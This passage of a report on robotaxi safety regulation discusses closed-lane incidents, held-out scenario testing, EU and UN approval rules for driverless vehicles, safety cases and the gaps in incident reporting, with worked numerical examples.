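A partial restriction works only if the company knows where problems will occur. Planned roadworks appear in schedules, but crews start late, move their cones or close a lane after a crash. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction, but that doesn't show whether the closures were outside the restricted area or the cars failed to follow the restriction.

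Combining the two remedies helps less if they miss the same closures. Suppose a company's map includes 95% of closures and its software recognises 95% of those it meets. If the gaps are unrelated, together they miss one closure in 400. But a crew that closes a lane in a hurry may put out few cones and notify nobody. If the software can't recognise any of the closures missing from the map, together they miss one in 20.

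Limits on where robotaxis may drive can also cause problems near the boundaries. In April 2024, a Waymo returning to its depot in San Francisco pulled into an area blocked by cones near a Highway 101 on-ramp. The only other route led onto the freeway, where Waymo's cars then needed a human driver. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* reports that human drivers and five more Waymos followed it into the closure. Roadside crews took up to 30 minutes to clear the lanes.

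A complete freeway ban is easier to enforce because the map shows where freeways are. It protects freeway workers, but the cars still encounter coned-off lanes on city streets. It would also do little about the hand-signal defect, since an officer may direct traffic at almost any junction. A robotaxi that had to avoid all temporary traffic control could hardly drive in a dense city.

### Closures the engineers have not seen

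If engineers adjust the software until it passes reconstructions of the 24 recorded entries, passing will show that those cases are fixed, but not that the car can handle the next closure. The Dash2Sim study found that training on roadworks in one city helped a planner in other cities, but handling a new city is different from handling a new kind of closure.

A held-out test would address this, with testers keeping some values of each factor secret from the engineers.

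| Factor | Engineers may use | Testers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between cones | 10 m; 20 m | 40 m; 20 m with three cones in a row missing |
| Signs | Advance closure sign; lit arrow board | Sign partly hidden by a truck; no sign |
| Police vehicles | None; parked on the shoulder with lights on | Blocking one lane; weaving across all lanes |
| Cars ahead | None; all move out of the closed lane | One drives through the cones; all slow down together |

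Four factors with four values each give 256 combinations. In 16 of them, the engineers may use every value, and the other 240 contain at least one value that is new to them. If the car stays out of the closed lane in those 16 but enters it more often as the number of new values rises, the fix is too closely tuned to the examples. If it stays out just as reliably with new values, the fix generalises, at least across these factors.

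Cone spacing shows why the held-back values matter. A car 2 metres wide and 4.7 metres long, moving sideways at 1 metre per second, takes two seconds to cross a line of cones. The gap must therefore be at least 4.7 metres plus the distance the car travels forward in those two seconds, which comes to 31.5 metres at 30 mph. Software that treats cones only as objects to avoid would stay out of a lane with cones 10 or 20 metres apart, and so appear to recognise the closure, but it could drive into one with cones 40 metres apart. At 65 mph the car needs a gap of almost 63 metres, which it would find where three cones in a row are missing from a line spaced at 20 metres.

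Software that has learned to follow other traffic will do well when everyone leaves the closed lane and badly when one driver goes through the cones, as in San Francisco in 2024. Testers also need runs with police but no cones, to cover traffic breaks. They need runs on open roads with a few stray cones as well, to catch a car that stops for no reason.

Testing ten small variations of each held-out combination would take 2,400 runs. If the car never entered a closed lane, the testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate across the set was below about one in 800. At that rate, a fleet that passed 1,000 such closures a night could still enter about one a night. A clean result would therefore justify a cautious return to freeways, but monitoring would need to continue. The testers would also need new closures for each later release, because the engineers can tune the software to any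 failure they have already seen.

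## Tests required before approval and reports collected afterwards

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways only after they had entered closed lanes, and it wants evidence that they can handle construction zones before it lets them return. The European Union requires this kind of evidence before a company's robotaxis carry passengers.

The EU uses type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle model and certifies it for sale across the union. The United States has no federal equivalent, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when reports or investigations point to a defect. Approval tests can detect only the failures that somebody thinks to test for, and regulators can learn of others from reports only after they have happened on the street.

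*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, including those that carry passengers within a predefined area, as robotaxis do. It has been in force since September 2022, but the exemptions that allow driverless vehicles apply only up to 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). That amendment is a step towards lifting the cap for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, but not yet for robotaxis.

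### The rule for a hidden child

The 2022 regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turns across traffic, sudden braking by the car ahead and people crossing the road. It gives many of them fixed values. When another road user cuts into the car's path, for example, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the closing speed, β is the deceleration from braking (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the delay before the brakes act (0.1 seconds), and τ is the time they take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the limit is 1.18 seconds. For a vehicle with standing passengers, which can't brake as hard when another vehicle cuts in, the limit is 2.47 seconds.

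This rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, which may exclude a child who steps out from behind a double-parked van. For pedestrians who cross from behind an obstruction, the regulation requires only that the car slow down by at least 20 km/h before the impact.

In the example from the start of this report, the car approaches the van at 40 km/h and hits the child at about 21 km/h. It slows by about 19 km/h, so it narrowly fails. But a car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h before hitting her would pass, and one that slows from 25 to 6 km/h would fail, although it would do far less harm.

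The collision in Santa Monica shows the same problem. Waymo says its car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph, a reduction of at least 18 km/h, so it may have fallen short of the EU's figure. A car that had arrived at the 25 mph speed limit and hit the girl at 12 mph would have met it. A fixed reduction in speed is therefore a poor measure of safe driving near hidden pedestrians, although an approval authority would probably not apply the rule so literally. The rule also doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian is when they appear, though it suggests the tests of Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, as guidance.

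The requirement that the car show "anticipatory behaviour" may protect a child better than a numerical requirement would. The car must keep risk low around pedestrians and cyclists, including those it can't yet see. This covers its speed of approach, which Waymo's reference driver model leaves out. But the requirement sets no speed, so the manufacturer and the authority still have to agree on how slowly the car must approach.

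### Scenarios beyond the list

Manufacturers must also generate their own scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" within the ODD. They start with the objects in the ODD and what each can do. For instance, a pedestrian can cross at a crosswalk, cross elsewhere or walk along the kerb. Manufacturers then choose the right response to each event, such as yielding or stopping. The regulation calls these ordinary situations nominal scenarios.

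Critical scenarios come from pushing the values in nominal scenarios to extremes or from hazard analyses such as STPA. Failure scenarios add faults in the car. The manufacturer then gives each scenario concrete values and provides evidence for them. These values shouldn't be limited to those in existing databases.

None of the robotaxis in the incidents below had to meet these rules, but comparing the incidents with the rules gives an idea of what the rules might have caught.

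| Incident | Relevant EU requirement | What a test could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk | A standard dummy may not make the software keep changing its label |
| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | After a crash, aim to stop in a safe state; resume only after a self-check or an operator's confirmation | Cruise's car pulled over to reach such a state, and a self-check may not look under the car |
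| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Include failures of remote assistance | One test car doesn't create a queue |
| Flood in San Antonio, 2026 | Avoid impassable objects | The examples include dustbins and fallen bicycles, but not water |
| Crash at a junction under police control, 2026 | Stop when an officer instructs it to | The test doesn't require the officer to disappear from view |
| Closed lanes, 2026 | Respond to cones, roadworks signs and access restrictions | The regulation doesn't specify a range of layouts |

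The regulation includes most of these situations in some form, but not the detail that caused the failure. A manufacturer could have added that detail through hazard analysis, but whether it had to depends on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". Cruise's staff considered it unrealistic to track a pedestrian through an impact with another car.

### Audits, road tests and simulators

The authority can't repeat all of the manufacturer's work, so it audits part of it. It reviews the documents, makes spot checks and examines the safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and fixing hazards. The certificate for that system lasts at most three years. The auditors must know ISO 21448, the standard for known and unknown hazards.

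The authority also conducts or witnesses tests on a track and on public roads. It chooses the combinations of speeds, targets and other values, which gives these tests some of the benefits of a held-out test. Both types of test must also check that the car doesn't disrupt traffic, for instance by stopping in its lane too often.

A test can require very few runs. The test of an officer's signal to stop covers going straight, turning left and turning right, each with no vehicle ahead, a car ahead and a motorcycle ahead. On a literal reading, that requires at least nine runs. If the car passes all nine, the authority can be 95% confident only that it fails in less than 28% of such cases. The tests can expose a crude fault, but evidence of a low failure rate has to come from elsewhere.

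The regulation suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European crash data for cars, trucks and buses. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule for miles without a failure, confirming the suggested limit with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis driving ten hours a day would need about five and a half years to reach that total, so no manufacturer can realistically confirm the limit by driving before approval.

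Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulation. The regulation requires an assessment of what the simulator can do, how accurate and technically correct it is, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the ODD. The manufacturer has to compare simulated results with those from physical tests, identify which inputs affect the results most, and add a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty.

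Suppose a simulator assumes that the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the child is 12 metres ahead and the car starts braking after half a second, it can stop in time from speeds of up to 35.7 km/h. If track tests show that the braking value could be 0.5 too high, the safe speed falls to 34.8 km/h, and the manufacturer should claim only the lower figure.

This works well for brakes. The behaviour of impatient drivers around a double-parked van is much harder to check, because a few staged encounters on a track can't show how often real drivers force their way through. The authority may test the complete simulator, but it may not overrule the manufacturer's judgment of its own simulation team's expertise. Simulation can't replace the minimum physical tests.

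### The UN regulation

The United Nations has written two similar texts: a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries with different systems, such as the United States. A UN working party adopted the draft in January 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Its parent forum adopted it on June 24, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

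The UN Regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News (2026) expected the rules to do so in about a month. In a treaty notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) still calls the regulation a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months.

Under the UN rules, a car must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules rely more on safety management, safety arguments and monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires virtual, track and road tests.

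The UN approach is more flexible than the EU's fixed list, but it depends more on the assessor. In a proposal to explain the UN Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission says that the scenarios for confirmatory tests depend on the ODD and on the scenarios in the manufacturer's own safety argument, and that assessors may run the tests in simulation. If the manufacturer overlooked a situation in both its argument and its simulator, an assessor who relied on them would probably overlook it too. Adding scenarios from other sources, such as recalls in other countries, would reduce that risk.

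The texts already matter outside Europe. China's delegate said her country is basing its national regulation on the draft, but with more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA asked for public comment on the Global Technical Regulation and how it could relate to future American rules.

### An argument that the risk is acceptable

The central document under the UN rules is the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, but doesn't prescribe particular road tests or set one acceptable level of risk.

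A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For school buses, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car does not pass a school bus that is loading children.
- **Argument:** the car recognises the signals from every direction, waits until they end, and doesn't let another function or a remote assistant override the wait.
- **Evidence:** track tests with different buses, simulations of long stops, tests with wrong answers from remote assistants, and records from the street.

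Unlike a list of passed tests, the argument lets a reader look for the missing step. Tests of whether the car recognises a bus would support only the first part of the argument. The courtesy feature that sent Waymo's cars past buses in 2025 and the wrong answer a remote assistant gave in January 2026 both concern the last part.

UL 4600 also expects companies to keep checking their claims after release. For instance, a company could track how many times its cars illegally pass a bus per 10,000 stopped buses. If the rate exceeds a limit set in advance, the claim is wrong even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to correct the car or the argument.

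A persuasive safety case can still leave out an important claim. To prevent this, UL 4600 lists many topics that the company must either address or justify leaving out. These lists help with hazards that somebody has already recognised. To find the others, the company depends on independent reviewers and on reports from vehicles operating on public roads.

### What each record leaves out

The EU requires such reports too. A manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision in which someone needs medical help, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a certain threshold. It has a month to report certain other problems, such as driving outside the ODD. Each year, it must also report on a wider list that includes newly identified scenarios, with totals per hour or kilometre driven. The list has no separate entry for blocked roads or for traffic violations that hurt nobody.

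The cars must also log every request to a remote operator and every reply, with the time, position and software version. Such logs could have shown how long Waymo's cars waited for answers during the San Francisco power cut. But the regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to publish the logs.

In the United States, NHTSA relies on a reporting order that covers automated driving systems and some driver assistance systems. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to continue collecting the reports for three years, with changes that reduce the burden on companies and focus on "safety critical information". If companies no longer have to report some minor collisions, their totals can fall even if their cars drive no better, which makes trends harder to interpret.

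California's April 2026 rules cover traffic violations by driverless cars as well as crashes. They also allow targeted restrictions, so the state can bar a company's cars from freeways without ending its whole service. However, the DMV can respond only to violations it learns about.

| Record | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Reportable collisions | A blocked fire engine, or an illegal pass that hurts nobody |
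| Police citations | Violations that lead to a citation | Violations that no officer sees or acts on |
| Cameras on Austin's school buses | Cars that illegally pass those buses | Other violations, and the cars that stop correctly |
| San Francisco's complaint and emergency logs | Obstructions that someone reports | Unreported stops, and often how long a stop lasted |
| A company's own monitoring | Potentially all of these, along with mileage | Events the company doesn't look for or publish |

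Reports from different sources can differ widely. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes in autumn 2025, while Waymo listed 12 citations. CNN's analysis of alleged traffic violations by robotaxis covers many events that a crash database would leave out.

Comparing two incomplete logs can help to estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose a city's complaint log contains 40 obstructions, the fire department's log contains 30, and 12 appear in both. The fire department's log therefore includes 12 of the city's 40, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all obstructions, there were 30/0.3 = 100 in total. The two logs contain 58 different obstructions, so 42 are missing from both.

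This method, known as capture–recapture, assumes that appearing in one log doesn't make an event more likely to appear in the other. A robotaxi that blocks a major junction for an hour will probably appear in both, which makes the estimated total too low. Even a good estimate of the total doesn't give a failure rate, because neither log contains the number of trips or miles. If complaints rise by 50% while the fleet's mileage doubles, complaints per mile have fallen by a quarter.

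### A low injury rate with repeated failures

Waymo's comparison with human drivers shows 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and it includes the mileage that city logs lack. Waymo produced the comparison itself, so independent checks of the benchmark and the crash counts matter. But a few missing reports are unlikely to explain such a large difference, since companies are much less likely to overlook a serious injury than a scraped bumper.

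This record averages over all driving, so it is consistent with the failures around school buses. At RAND's rate for human drivers, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cause about three injuries a week. Suppose the fleet causes only 0.3, a reduction of 90%, but illegally passes five school buses a week. If one pass in 10,000 injures a child, the passes add one injury every 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. The weekly average rises from 0.3 to 0.3005, a change too small to notice in the crash statistics.

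The risk still falls on a small group of children who rely on drivers to stop. It could also grow quickly if a software update made the passes more common or closer to the children. The injury rate would show the problem only after children had been hurt.

That rate doesn't count obstructions, so a fleet could prevent many injuries on the road and still cause serious harm, for instance by delaying an ambulance.

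Regulators could find such problems by asking for rates in particular situations, such as illegal passes per stopped school bus, entries per closed lane and minutes of obstruction per 1,000 trips. NHTSA asked Waymo for some of these figures in its school-bus investigation. If operators had to report them for every software release, regulators could spot a regression within weeks, even if no one had been hurt.
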